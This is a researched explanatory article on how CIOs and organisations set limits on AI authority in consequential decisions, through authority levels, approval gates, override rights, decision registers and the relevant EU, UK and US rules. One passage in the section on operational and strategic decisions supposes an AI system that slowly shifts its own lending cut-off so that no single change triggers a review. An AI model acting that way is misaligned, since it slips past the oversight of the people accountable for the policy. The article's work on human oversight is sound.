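# How chief information officers limit AI's role in consequential decisions

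## What a CIO can and cannot decide about AI

A chief information officer (CIO) is the executive who runs an organisation's information systems, including the software, the data, the networks and the staff who maintain them. William Synnott, formerly of the Bank of Boston, and William Gruber, a former management professor at MIT, first defined the role in 1981. According to TechTarget's *Roles and responsibilities guide What does a CIO do*, two CIOs may now have entirely different duties depending on their employer, though most are responsible for the computer systems that everyone else in the organisation depends on.

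Those systems now include artificial intelligence (AI). A bank's CIO controls which data an AI system can read, which other systems it can change, and whether it runs at all, but has no authority to decide who should get a loan. This mismatch matters most for consequential decisions, meaning those that, if wrong, would seriously harm a person or the organisation's money, operations or legal position.

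### The powers of the post

A CIO can configure an AI system, set technical standards for it, deny it access to other systems, switch it off, or refuse to buy it. Control over access is probably the strongest of these powers, because an AI system with no account in the payments system cannot pay anyone, however capable its underlying model. Controlling access has become more awkward now that employees outside the technology department can build AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step actions in other systems with limited human intervention. In TechTarget's *How a CIO guides agentic AI with structured governance*, Joe Locandro, CIO of the software support company Rimini Street, divided the people who want to build agents into IT developers, business "super users" and everybody else. He wants each group to have different access rights, and he wants someone to decide whether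 an agent may only read a database or may also write to it.

A CIO can set standards that require every AI system to log its actions, or to connect to company data only through an approved interface. A department that wants something else then has to ask for an exception.

Few private companies publish their CIO's powers, but US federal law defines those of agency CIOs. The U.S. Code's *Resources, planning, and portfolio management* provisions bar large federal agencies other than the Department of Defense from signing an information technology contract until the CIO has reviewed and approved it, or has taken full part in the process that approved it. The CIO also approves the agency's technology budget request. The CIO may delegate approval of smaller contracts, but only to a direct report.

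Practice has fallen well short of this. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, took a random sample of 96 technology contracts at 10 agencies for a 2018 report and found that only 11 had the required CIO review and approval. GAO later examined the Department of Veterans Affairs and found no evidence of CIO approval for about 39% of 11,644 contract actions from March 2018 to the end of fiscal year 2021, a GAO director told Federal News Network. Washington Technology's *CIO left out of many VA IT contract awards* (2023) reported that contracting offices may have omitted or misidentified purchases that the CIO should have seen, which is the likely reason for the gap. These figures cover technology in general and predate the recent spread of AI agents. Still, a CIO cannot limit a system they don't know about, and AI is easy to miss because it can arrive as a new feature in software the organisation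 already owns or as an employee's private subscription. AI that people use without the technology function's knowledge or approval is usually called shadow AI.

Most CIOs can order staff to revoke an AI system's credentials immediately, but they may not have the authority to end the programme that depends on it. In US federal agencies, the agency head makes that decision. *CIO Responsibilities*, the US government's list of statutory duties, has the CIO monitor technology programmes and advise the agency head on whether to continue, modify or terminate them.

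### What belongs to other people

The head of lending decides which credit risks a bank will take. Line managers and the personnel department decide whom to hire, the commercial side sets prices, and the chief executive and the board set strategy. A CIO who adjusts the cut-off score in a lending model changes the bank's lending policy, perhaps without noticing. That is a good reason for the head of lending to specify the cut-off in writing.

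In CIO&Leader's *From AI pilots to production*, Kumar Vikas, an executive at the consultancy Bounteous x Accolite, proposed that technology teams own the AI platform and its integration, security and monitoring, while business leaders own the decision the AI supports and the consequences when its output is wrong. This is one consultant's opinion, but it fits an older arrangement for data. According to *Extended Accountability of the CIO*, published by the IT governance association ISACA, the IT department largely protects an organisation's information even where it does not own it.

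In *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) similarly instructs agencies to separate authorising an information system from accepting the risk of a particular AI use. OMB encourages agencies to assign risk acceptance to officials who are accountable for the mission outcome. A system can therefore pass its security review before anyone has agreed to bear the risk of using it to, say, screen benefit claims.

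The newest of several posts alongside the CIO is the chief AI officer. Dayaratna (2026), writing for the research firm IDC in *The Chief AI Officer*, argued that companies need a single executive accountable for AI strategy, outcomes, risk and scale. Microsoft, which sells tools for building and governing agents, sponsored the work, which is a reason to discount it somewhat. US federal agencies must have a chief AI officer, and the agency head may give the post to the CIO. The officer keeps the inventory of AI uses and oversees the checks on those that significantly affect rights or safety. The officer may also waive some of those checks in writing, but may not delegate that power.

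The chief information security officer protects data and systems against attack and misuse, and reports to the CIO or the chief executive. The risk team assesses how much loss the organisation can tolerate, and the legal department works out what the law permits. Organisations often bring these people together in a committee. OMB requires the large agencies to have one, chaired by an official at deputy secretary level, with the chief AI officer as vice-chair and members from offices including technology, security, budget, legal, privacy and civil rights.

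Rimini Street has a smaller committee, with members from personnel, technology, legal and the business side. Anyone who wants to buy AI software fills in a form listing the expected benefits, and a working group assesses it before the committee decides. Locandro says the committee turned down one product because another company was suing the vendor for copyright infringement, and a second because staff wanted to use it to judge individual employees' performance. A CIO acting alone might well have lacked the standing to refuse the second product, because the objection was about how the company treats its staff and had little to do with technology.

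### From informing to acting

People often mean different things when they say AI "makes decisions." Suppose a bakery owner asks a bank for €40,000 to buy an oven.

When an AI system *informs*, it gathers the bakery's accounts and repayment history, flags that last year's tax return is missing, and gives all this to a loan officer, who judges the case. The system already has some influence because it selects what the officer sees. If it *recommends*, it adds a proposed answer, such as "decline", and a reason, such as that repayments would take too much of the bakery's monthly cash, but the officer still makes the decision. When it *decides*, "decline" becomes the bank's answer without a person weighing the case. When it *acts*, it also carries out the answer. It sends the refusal letter and closes the file or, if the answer is yes, opens the account and transfers the €40,000.

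Engineers drew distinctions of this kind long before language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) begins its short history of them with a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea vehicles. Raja Parasuraman and colleagues later refined the scale by separating four stages that can each be automated to a different degree: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

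In 2025 and 2026, companies began to hand over the last stage to AI in ordinary office work. A chatbot that drafts a poor refusal letter wastes an officer's time, but an agent with access to the mail system sends the letter. Adoption varies by function. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reported a McKinsey survey of 1,719 respondents in May and June 2026, in which 12% said their organisations were scaling agents in IT, the highest share for any function, against 3% in manufacturing. Many CIOs are therefore meeting the problem in their own department first.

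### Five levels of authority

An authority level sets how far AI may go in a given decision. Five levels are enough for most policies, and the bakery's application could be handled under any of them.

| Authority level | What the AI may do | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Barred | Nothing; it has no role in the case | Handles the whole application |
| Informs | Gathers and summarises the facts | Weighs them and answers |
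| Recommends | Proposes an answer with reasons | Decides, and enters the decision in the lending system |
| Acts after approval | Prepares the letter or payment and holds it | Says yes before anything leaves the bank |
| Acts within limits | Answers and pays unaided if the loan is under the bank's cap | Sets the cap, watches the results, changes decisions where needed |

The table has no separate row for deciding. An AI decision that waits for consent falls under "acts after approval", and one that takes effect without it falls under "acts within limits". A person makes the final decision under both "recommends" and "acts after approval", but agreeing with the AI takes more work under "recommends". There, the officer has to write up the decision herself, while under "acts after approval" she can release what the AI has prepared with a click. If a clerk simply types in whatever the AI proposes,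 the AI is effectively making the decision, even if the policy classifies it as something else.

An authority level applies to a kind of decision rather than to a whole product. The same system might request missing tax returns on its own, recommend whether to approve small loans, and only provide information on large ones. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue that autonomy is a design decision that people can make separately from capability. They imagine several versions of an agent, all with the same model, the same tools and the same request for a report on generative AI's economic impact. In the most restricted version, the user plans the research and asks the agent for summaries and search terms. In a freer version, the agent does nearly everything and stops only for things such as a password or a sign-off. In the freest version, it writes the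 whole report, and the user can only read its logs or shut it down. The argument is conceptual and has no experiment behind it, but its practical consequence seems right: a better model is not in itself a reason to raise an authority level.

Feng and colleagues named their five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Other scales name levels after the AI's role, sometimes using the same words. In a scale by Morris and colleagues that *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces, "consultant" means an AI that helps only when a human calls on it. In Feng and colleagues' scale, the consultant is the human, and the agent runs the work. A policy that allowed AI "at consultant level" could authorise either arrangement, so it is safer to write down what the AI may do.

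### Four instruments

Setting a level achieves little until something holds the AI to it. Four instruments do this work.

A *scope limit* is a rule on which decisions, data, systems, amounts or actions an AI system may touch, such as the bank's cap on unaided loans. An *approval gate* is a point at which the AI's proposed action waits until an authorised person approves it. An *override right* lets a person change an AI decision that would otherwise stand. *Named accountability* makes specific people responsible for the result. The decision owner, usually in the business unit, answers for the decision's outcome, and the system owner, usually in the technology function, answers for the AI system's operation. In the bakery's case, these might be the head of small-business lending and a manager on the CIO's staff.

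Scope limits and gates are separate controls, and a CIO can tighten either without the other. Feng and colleagues describe an agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day without supervision, and another that has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback. Singapore's infocomm and media authority, IMDA, included both controls in its January 2026 *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which covers agents' limits and permissions, the allocation of responsibilities and human oversight. According to FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new model AI governance framework for agentic AI*, organisations should, under the framework, restrict agents' autonomy and their access to tools and data, and define checkpoints that require human approval.

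A person can stop the AI under either a gate or an override right, but the two differ in what happens when nobody acts. Suppose the bank receives 200 loan applications a day and its officers have time for 150. Under a gate, the other 50 applicants wait, whereas under an override right they get the AI's answer without anyone having read it. If the AI is wrong in 4% of cases, on average two of those 50 get a wrong answer that stands until somebody complains. An override may also come too late, since changing the decision does not bring back €40,000 that the bank has already paid out.

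An approval gate can fail less visibly when the officer approves everything. Feng and colleagues observed that an agent that needs only a simple approval carries much the same risks as one that needs none. They also doubted that an agent can reliably tell which of its actions are consequential enough to need approval. This is a reason for people to decide in advance which actions require it, by amount or type, instead of leaving the agent to judge when to ask.

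### Operational and strategic decisions

How well this works depends on the kind of decision. Operational decisions are numerous and similar, and their results can be measured. A bank that makes thousands of small loans a year can compare the AI's predictions with actual repayments, calculate the error rate, and raise or lower the cap. Mistakes cost the bank money, but they also give it evidence for setting the cap.

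Strategic decisions are rare and unique, and their results are slow to appear. If the same bank is considering buying a competitor, it has only one case, and it will never learn what would have happened had it chosen otherwise. Several years may pass before anyone can judge the purchase, and by then the market, the managers and the AI model will all have changed. The CIO therefore has no error rate from which to set a cap. An approval gate also adds little, because the board has to vote on the purchase anyway, and the AI influences the directors before the vote, through the analysis they read.

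A decision can be consequential without being strategic. Refusing one loan is an operational decision, but it may close a bakery. The line between operational and strategic decisions is also not always clear. Applying a lending cut-off to one applicant is operational, while choosing the cut-off is closer to strategy because it determines what kind of bank this will be. An AI system allowed to adjust its own cut-off slightly each week could, over a year, end the bank's lending to small shops without any single change large enough to trigger a review. Whoever sets the AI's scope limit has to decide whether it may change such rules or only apply them, and the CIO should get the answer from the head of lending before configuring anything.

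## Legal rules that already limit AI in decisions

Agreement between the head of lending and the CIO is not enough to let an AI system refuse the baker's loan on its own. Data protection and employment laws give a person some role in certain decisions, and company policy can expand that role but not reduce it. In early October 2026, some of these rules were in force and others were due to take effect between January 2027 and August 2028.

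Nearly all of these rules protect individuals. EU data protection law covers a baker who trades under her own name, but it generally doesn't cover a refusal to a limited company. An AI agent that pays a supplier twice or halts a production line can often do serious damage without breaking any of these rules. The law therefore covers only some consequential decisions, and a company has to set its own limits on the others.

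### Fully automated decisions in the EU

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives two examples: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruitment without human intervention. The UK's legislation archive keeps the original text of the article as *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*.

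The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, as the law firm Bristows explained in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* The article therefore protects people even if they don't invoke the "right" it describes. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, lists three exceptions: the person's express consent, necessity for a contract, and authorisation by EU or national law. A company that relies on consent or a contract must also let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. A bank may therefore let AI decide small personal loans at the "acts within limits" level only if an exception applies and, in most cases, someone with the authority to change the decision is available to review it.

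In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU ruled that a credit agency's calculation of how likely someone is to repay can itself be an automated decision. This applies if the company receiving the score "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract, according to the court's order as reproduced by the law firm Michalsons. In this case, the German credit agency SCHUFA had scored a woman, and a lender then refused her a loan. Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* highlights the court's observation that a low score leads a bank to refuse the loan in almost all cases. The CJEU left the German court to decide whether a national exemption allowed the scoring anyway.

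A company's own policy would probably class a score like SCHUFA's as "recommends" or even "informs", but the CJEU judged the score by how lenders used it. If a bank's officers refuse 196 of every 200 applicants whom the AI marks as poor risks, the bank will struggle to argue that the AI is only one input among several. The court set no percentage, and high agreement alone doesn't prove that officers defer to the AI, since they have little reason to depart from an accurate system. But the bank would still need other evidence that its officers make their own judgments, such as files in which they recorded facts the score did not reflect.

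The controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the personal data, is liable. Regulators can fine it up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and people it harms can claim compensation. Since the SCHUFA ruling, a company that sells a decisive credit score can also breach Article 22, even though the lender makes the final decision on the loan.

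### Oversight duties under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, even where a person makes the final decision. High-risk systems include AI for hiring and managing workers, judging individuals' creditworthiness, pricing life and health insurance, admitting students and deciding on public benefits. AI that performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task can fall outside this class, unless it profiles people.

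Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to build it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. The deployer must also monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and tell employees before using such a system on them at work.

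Neither article requires a person to approve each decision, except for certain biometric identifications, which two people must confirm. A bank must comply with both the AI Act and Article 22 of the GDPR. A trained supervisor who watches a lending system and can halt it might well satisfy the AI Act, but would not usually satisfy Article 22, because refused applicants would still have received decisions that no person made.

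Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a week earlier the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which Cooley (2026) identifies as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists employment, education and access to essential services in that group, and gives 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products already covered by EU product safety law. The delay does not change Article 22, so an employer that lets AI reject job applicants on its own cannot wait until December 2027 to fix that process.

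A deployer that breaches Article 26 of the EU AI Act risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. A deployer can also become a provider, which has many more duties, by giving a system a new high-risk purpose. This may happen when a CIO's staff configure a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants.

### The UK's looser version

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since replaced Article 22 in its own version with Articles 22A to 22D, according to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*. The new articles, which the official archive publishes under the same title, allow a company to make most significant decisions about people entirely by machine. The company must tell them about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter conditions apply when the decision draws on sensitive data such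 as health or ethnicity.

In the UK, a decision counts as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. If a British lender's human review fails this test, its decision is still lawful in most cases, provided that it offers the required safeguards. In an EU country such as France, the same decision may be unlawful. The controller is liable in both countries.

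### California's privacy and employment rules

California has general rules for automated decisions and a new set for discipline and dismissal. The general rules come from the California Privacy Protection Agency and apply to businesses covered by the state's consumer privacy act. They cover decisions to provide or deny financial services, housing, education, work and healthcare when technology replaces or substantially replaces a human decision-maker. Businesses that already use the technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

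The agency's rules on automated decisions do not apply if a decision meets the definition of human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output and use it in the decision, must analyse it together with any other relevant information, and must have the authority to make or change the decision. Otherwise, the business must give notice beforehand, explain the decision on request, and let people opt out, subject to exceptions. One exception applies if people can appeal to a person who can overturn the result. The agency and the state attorney general can penalise businesses that do not comply.

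The employment law is newer and narrower. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it applies from 1 July 2027. Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or fire an employee. An employer that relies primarily on such a system must direct a person to corroborate the output, using the data behind it or other material such as personnel files, the employee's work or witness interviews. If the person cannot corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision. The employee must receive a separate written notice that the employer relied primarily on the system and that a person reviewed the decision. The notice must include contact details for someone who can answer questions.

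The law does not define "primarily," and National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* (2026) expects employers and employees to fight over its meaning in court. An employer might avoid the corroboration duty by claiming that a manager's opinion weighed slightly more than the AI's score. But once someone shows that the employer used such a system, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. This clause refers to "disciplinary or deactivation" decisions, while the main duty refers to discipline and termination. The successive amendments in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators struck "deactivation" from the main duties but left it here, so the difference is probably a drafting error. National Law Review reads the clause as covering dismissals.

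The employer faces a civil penalty of $500 per violation, which is small for a large company, but public prosecutors may also seek punitive damages and legal fees. Legislators removed a provision that would have let workers sue for damages. National Law Review still expects some employees to try to sue under California's Private Attorneys General Act, which lets them enforce the labour code for themselves and their colleagues.

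### Colorado's replacement law

Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement for Colorado's 2024 AI Act on 14 May 2026, weeks before the act was due to take effect, as Morrison Foerster (2026) reported. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Older guides to Colorado's AI Act describe the 2024 version, which never applied.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers "consequential decisions" in education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, healthcare and essential public services. It applies when automated technology *materially influences* the decision, meaning its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for instance by ranking, scoring or recommending. California's privacy rules no longer apply once a competent person is properly involved, but Colorado's law still applies if an AI's score helped determine a lending decision, even when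 a loan officer studied the whole file.

The law exempts AI that only summarises or organises information for a person to review, if it produces no score, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the decision. It also exempts a general chatbot if nobody markets, configures or intends it for consequential decisions and an acceptable use policy forbids using its content in them. This second exemption gives CIOs an unusually direct legal reason to put a scope limit in writing. It would probably not cover an employer that publishes the policy and then configures the chatbot to rank applicants.

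Colorado's law is broader but requires less human work up front. The company must notify people that it uses the technology. If the result is adverse, the company has 30 days to describe the decision and the technology's role in it. The person may then ask for meaningful human review "to the extent commercially reasonable", a condition that could excuse companies from much of this duty. The reviewer must be trained for the task and have authority to approve, modify or override the decision. The reviewer must also consider the relevant primary evidence available, not default to the system's output, and know enough about the system to understand its limitations and the main factors behind its output. Companies must keep records of compliance for at least three years after each decision.

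The attorney general still has to finalize the detailed rules. The Colorado Department of Law (2026) filed a draft on 11 August. The public may comment until at least 26 October, and the final rules are due before 1 January, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* (2026). The law firm Ogletree Deakins (2026) reported that the draft stresses the reviewer's independence and authority to override. If the final rules keep that emphasis, the officer who refused a loan may not be the right person to reconsider it.

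Only the attorney general can enforce the duties on disclosure and review, and can act against both the developer and the company that deploys the system. A refused applicant cannot sue under them. Another provision voids contract clauses that would indemnify a party for its own discriminatory use of the technology (Holland & Knight, 2026), so a bank and its software vendor cannot use their contract to pass that liability to each other. CIOs who have signed contracts with such clauses should have them reread before January.

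### Bank supervision

US bank supervisors look first at the model rather than at decisions about individual customers. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance known as SR 11-7. It covers quantitative models used across a bank, including those from vendors, so it applies to decisions that privacy laws don't cover, such as how much capital to hold. The guidance doesn't require anyone to approve individual loans. Its central demand is "effective challenge", which means that informed people, independent enough to be objective, must test the model's assumptions and have the influence to get it changed.

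Supervisory guidance is not binding like a statute, and customers cannot sue under it. But supervisors hold the board and senior management accountable and can order a bank to correct weak practices. It is less clear how far the guidance covers newer AI. Monitaur, which sells AI governance software and benefits from any apparent gap in the rules, has written that a more recent letter, SR 26-2, excludes generative and agentic AI from the scope of model-risk management. A bank's lawyers should check the letter before anyone relies on that claim. Even if Monitaur is right, the bank would still have to follow consumer law.

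### When human review counts as real

Most of these laws depend on whether a person was really involved in the decision. The best-known ruling on this point came in April 2023, when the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided a case against Uber brought by drivers from the UK and Portugal whom the company had accused of fraud and shut out of its app. Uber argued that no machine had decided alone, because a specialist risk team in Kraków had reviewed the cases. A lower court had accepted this argument in 2021.

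The appeal court considered the human contribution to Uber's deactivation decisions little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge its reviewers had, and nobody had spoken to the drivers before deactivating them. The court ordered Uber to give drivers information about how it had reached the automated decisions. It did not need to find that the software was wrong about the fraud.

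That result was in line with guidelines Europe's data protection authorities had adopted in 2018. Under these guidelines, a company cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee routinely apply the machine's output. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. California's privacy rules and Colorado's law have similar requirements, though only Colorado's definition includes the condition that the reviewer must not default to the system.

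Authority is the easiest of these to document, since a job description is enough. Attention is harder to document, because an approval log with a name and a time shows only that an authorised person clicked, which Uber could presumably have shown as well. A more useful record would include the evidence the reviewer opened, her reason for agreeing or disagreeing, and any reply from the person affected. The CIO's staff can configure the system to capture most of this, and doing so before a dispute is much easier than reconstructing the record afterwards.

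The American laws would probably not have helped the Uber drivers much. Colorado's employment provisions concern jobs that create an employer-employee relationship, and its law exempts fraud prevention technology. California's new law protects employees, and its main duties no longer mention deactivation. A company that operates in several places could write a separate rule for each, but would probably find it simpler to have a trained person examine the evidence before any adverse decision about an individual and to review the decision again on request.

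None of these rules requires reviewers to catch a minimum share of the AI's errors, so a diligent, well-trained reviewer could pass every legal test and still miss most of the errors. The law leaves it to the company to design a review that catches them.

| Type of decision | Minimum human role |
|---|---|
| Credit, hiring and similar decisions about individuals, EU | A person genuinely decides, unless consent, a contract or a statute permits automation; a person then reconsiders on request in most cases |
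| The same decisions, UK | None beforehand in most cases; a person reconsiders on request |
| High-risk AI systems, EU, from 2 December 2027 (in regulated products, 2 August 2028) | In addition, trained people oversee the system and can override or stop it |
| Lending, housing, education, work and healthcare, California, from 1 January 2027 | A person with authority analyses the output and other evidence; otherwise the business owes notice and an opt-out or appeal |
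| Discipline and dismissal, California, from 1 July 2027 | A person corroborates the output before the employer acts on it, if the employer relies primarily on AI |
| Adverse decisions in Colorado's covered fields, from 1 January 2027 | A trained person with power to override reviews on request, where commercially reasonable |
| Decisions that rest on bank models, US | Independent, informed people challenge the model; no set role in each decision |
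| Supplier payments, production and company strategy | Generally none under these rules |

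## Listing the decisions and setting AI's authority in each

The law sets minimum requirements by type of decision, such as lending or dismissal. A CIO who has only a list of AI products therefore can't tell which requirements apply, or where the company needs limits of its own. The company needs a *decision register* that lists each kind of decision AI makes or influences and how much authority AI is allowed in each.

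A single tool is often involved in several decisions. An agent that handles supplier invoices might check whether an invoice matches the purchase order, pay it, hold it if something is wrong, and accept a supplier's new bank details. In ABP Live's *Just Because AI Can Act Independently Doesn't Mean It Should*, the founder of an automation company argued that paying a matching invoice and holding one that conflicts with the contract are very different decisions, even if the same agent could do both. He offers no data, but the distinction is sound because a mistaken payment costs the company money, while a mistaken hold may leave a small supplier unable to pay its staff.

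One decision can also involve several tools. A company might screen CVs with one vendor's product and summarise interviews with another's, and each looks harmless in an inventory of tools. Only an entry for the decision "whom to hire" lists them together and shows how little of an application any person reads.

The CIO still needs the inventory of tools, to catch agents that would otherwise escape the register. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites a survey in which 82% of organisations discovered unapproved agents at work, and only a fifth had a procedure for shutting down agents they no longer needed. The survey was done for a vendor of control tools, so the figures are rough. The paper proposes that a specific person own each agent and state in a single line what it is for. The agent would get only the permissions it needs for that job, and it would stop on a set date unless someone renewed it.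 *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that when agents pass work to one another, no agent may hold a right that whoever delegated the work lacks.

A workable entry in a decision register names the decision, the decision owner, the systems involved and their owners, the AI's authority level, the scope limit, and the date on which the authority level lapses unless the decision owner renews it. Without that date, a level chosen for a three-month trial can easily become permanent.

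### Finding the hidden decisions

Companies tend to overlook decisions that a person signs off on when the AI's part looks like preparation. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes such decisions. It covers any system that makes or supports an administrative decision at any point in the process, even if an officer makes the final decision. This includes systems that show the officer a score, recommendation or summary, and systems that sort applications by complexity using criteria the machine defines. A system that only checks whether an applicant has filled in every mandatory field is not covered, because that work is clerical.

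Whether a system falls within the guide's scope depends more on how it is used than on its technology. An AI summary of a client's file is in scope if officers use it to judge eligibility, but an AI summary of a news article for colleagues is not. Even a simple set of rules can be in scope if staff wrote the rules from their own judgment. A company shouldn't copy this scope unchanged, though, because it covers decisions that can affect the rights, privileges or interests of people and businesses. It would miss an AI forecast that leads a manufacturer to order far too much steel.

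A ranking becomes a decision when nobody reads the whole list. If 400 people apply for a job and the recruiter reads only the 40 whom the AI ranks highest, the AI has in effect rejected the other 360, even if the policy says it only sorts them. According to *When is a decision automated*, the UK's Home Office defended a visa-streaming tool this way, saying it was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". The Home Office promised to review the tool and to stop using it in August 2020, before a court could hear the case, so no court ruled on the argument. The CIO's staff can find such rankings by searching the logs for items that an AI system scored and no employee opened.

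*Summaries* are harder to check because a reader can't see what is missing. Suppose a logistics manager asks an AI system to condense a 60-page report on late deliveries. The report offers five remedies, the summary mentions three, and she picks one of the three. The AI has removed two options without recommending anything. One way to check is to take 20 summaries that led to a decision, list the options and objections in the original documents, and count how many the summaries left out.

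*Bought software* can suddenly start making decisions, for instance when a vendor's update lets a customer service system issue refunds. MSD, a pharmaceutical company with 75,000 employees, restricts AI agents inside bought software to the vendor's own product by default. In the May 2026 version of its framework, IMDA explains that vendors test these features within their own products, but actions that cross platforms may not have been thoroughly tested. MSD's default would keep a refund agent out of the company's other systems, but it wouldn't stop the agent from giving bad refunds inside the vendor's product, so the list of decisions needs an entry for refunds too.

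Interviews with managers will miss many of these cases, because people tend to describe the process they believe they follow. It is probably more reliable to pick ten recent outcomes, such as a rejected applicant, a late payment and a cancelled order, and trace each one back through everything that shaped what the final decision-maker saw.

A large company could end up with thousands of entries this way. EDPS (2026), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, advises making oversight proportionate to risk, with more formal and fail-safe processes where the risk to people's rights is high and lighter ones elsewhere. The register can follow the same principle, with similar decisions sharing an entry and trivial ones getting only a line.

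### Six questions for each decision

The decision owner and the CIO can rank the decisions with six questions.

| Criterion | Test question |
|---|---|
| Severity | What is the worst that one plausible error could do, and to whom? |
| Reversibility | If someone discovers the error next week, what can nobody undo? |
| Number of cases | How many people or payments could the same error reach before anyone stopped it? |
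| Speed | How long can the decision wait before the delay itself does harm? |
| Chance of noticing an error | Who would notice a wrong answer, and would they have a reason to report it? |
| Effect on rights | Does the decision affect someone's job, credit, home, health, liberty or legal claims? |

A decision is often harder to reverse once someone outside the company has relied on it. IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which can easily be rescheduled, with one that emails outsiders. A change that creates a contract or a sale is also hard to undo, even if the database entry takes a second to correct.

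When an AI handles a large number of cases, one faulty rule can do the same damage thousands of times. Yet high volume also tempts companies to give the AI more authority, because human review is expensive. The need for speed can also lead them to give it too much. If a suspicious card payment can't wait for a person, the bank has a reason to let the AI block that payment for an hour, but not to let it close the account.

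Whether anyone notices an error depends mostly on whom it harms. A supplier will probably call if the agent underpays it, but may keep quiet if the agent pays it twice. When a CV screener wrongly rejects applicants, they usually can't tell that it made a mistake, and the company never sees how well they would have done the job. A low number of complaints is therefore weak evidence of good hiring decisions.

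When Dayos, an automation company based in Singapore, handed its own IT support requests to an AI agent, it scored each type of request on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review every step, according to IMDA. The agent handles about 60% of requests without an engineer, including password resets and access requests, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, which an engineer has to approve. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes and new software releases.

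Dayos replaced its old support system in 45 days and saved $121,000 a year in licence costs. However, the case study gives no error rates, and Dayos sells the software described in it. Dayos's view that password resets are fully reversible also seems optimistic. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, the impostor can copy confidential files, and a second reset won't undo that.

### What scoring tools add

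Several published tools turn questions like these into a score. Canadian federal departments must use the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which has 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points. The percentage score places a system in one of four impact levels, and the level determines requirements such as how much humans must be involved. A system's score drops by 15% if the department's safeguards earn at least 80% of the points available for them. In a 2024 version, the Secretariat described decisions at the lowest level as "reversible and brief" and those at the highest as "irreversible and perpetual".

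Because the tool adds up points, mild answers can offset a serious one. The questions about impact carry at most 52 points and the question about the type of decision carries 8. A system with the maximum on both and no other points would score 60 out of 169, or 36%, and land in Level II, "moderate impact". Real systems would score points elsewhere, but a company that borrows the tool should read the individual answers as well as the total. It should also change the instruction that departments choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer, because this makes systems they know less about look safer.

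The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* combines answers better. Users rate an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including reversibility, how widely an error could spread, and harm that accumulates. A single 3 puts the agent in the highest risk tier, whatever its average. But the result still depends on the ratings, and some in the framework's own examples look doubtful. A typical payments agent gets the lowest rating for reversibility and for "action authority", although the rubric reserves that rating for agents that only read or advise. This puts the payments agent in the middle tier, below a question-and-answer tool that handles regulated data.

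Liu, Saxena and Asthana, who created ARC, call these scores illustrative and acknowledge that users may interpret the rubric differently. But a company that copied the scores would put tighter controls on the tool that answers questions than on the tool that spends the company's money.

Other tools grade an agent's autonomy instead of the risk in the decision. Feng and colleagues proposed a test in which the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it fails, a person gives it progressively more help, starting with simple approvals, until it passes. The agent's autonomy level depends on the least help it needs to pass. An outside body would then certify the highest level the agent may operate at, and the developer would have to renew the certificate whenever the agent got new tools or moved to a new environment.

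*Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) grades agents by inspecting their code, and its pilot covered selected applications built with the AutoGen framework. Inspecting the code costs less than running the agent, but Feng and colleagues point out that it doesn't capture how people and the agent interact.

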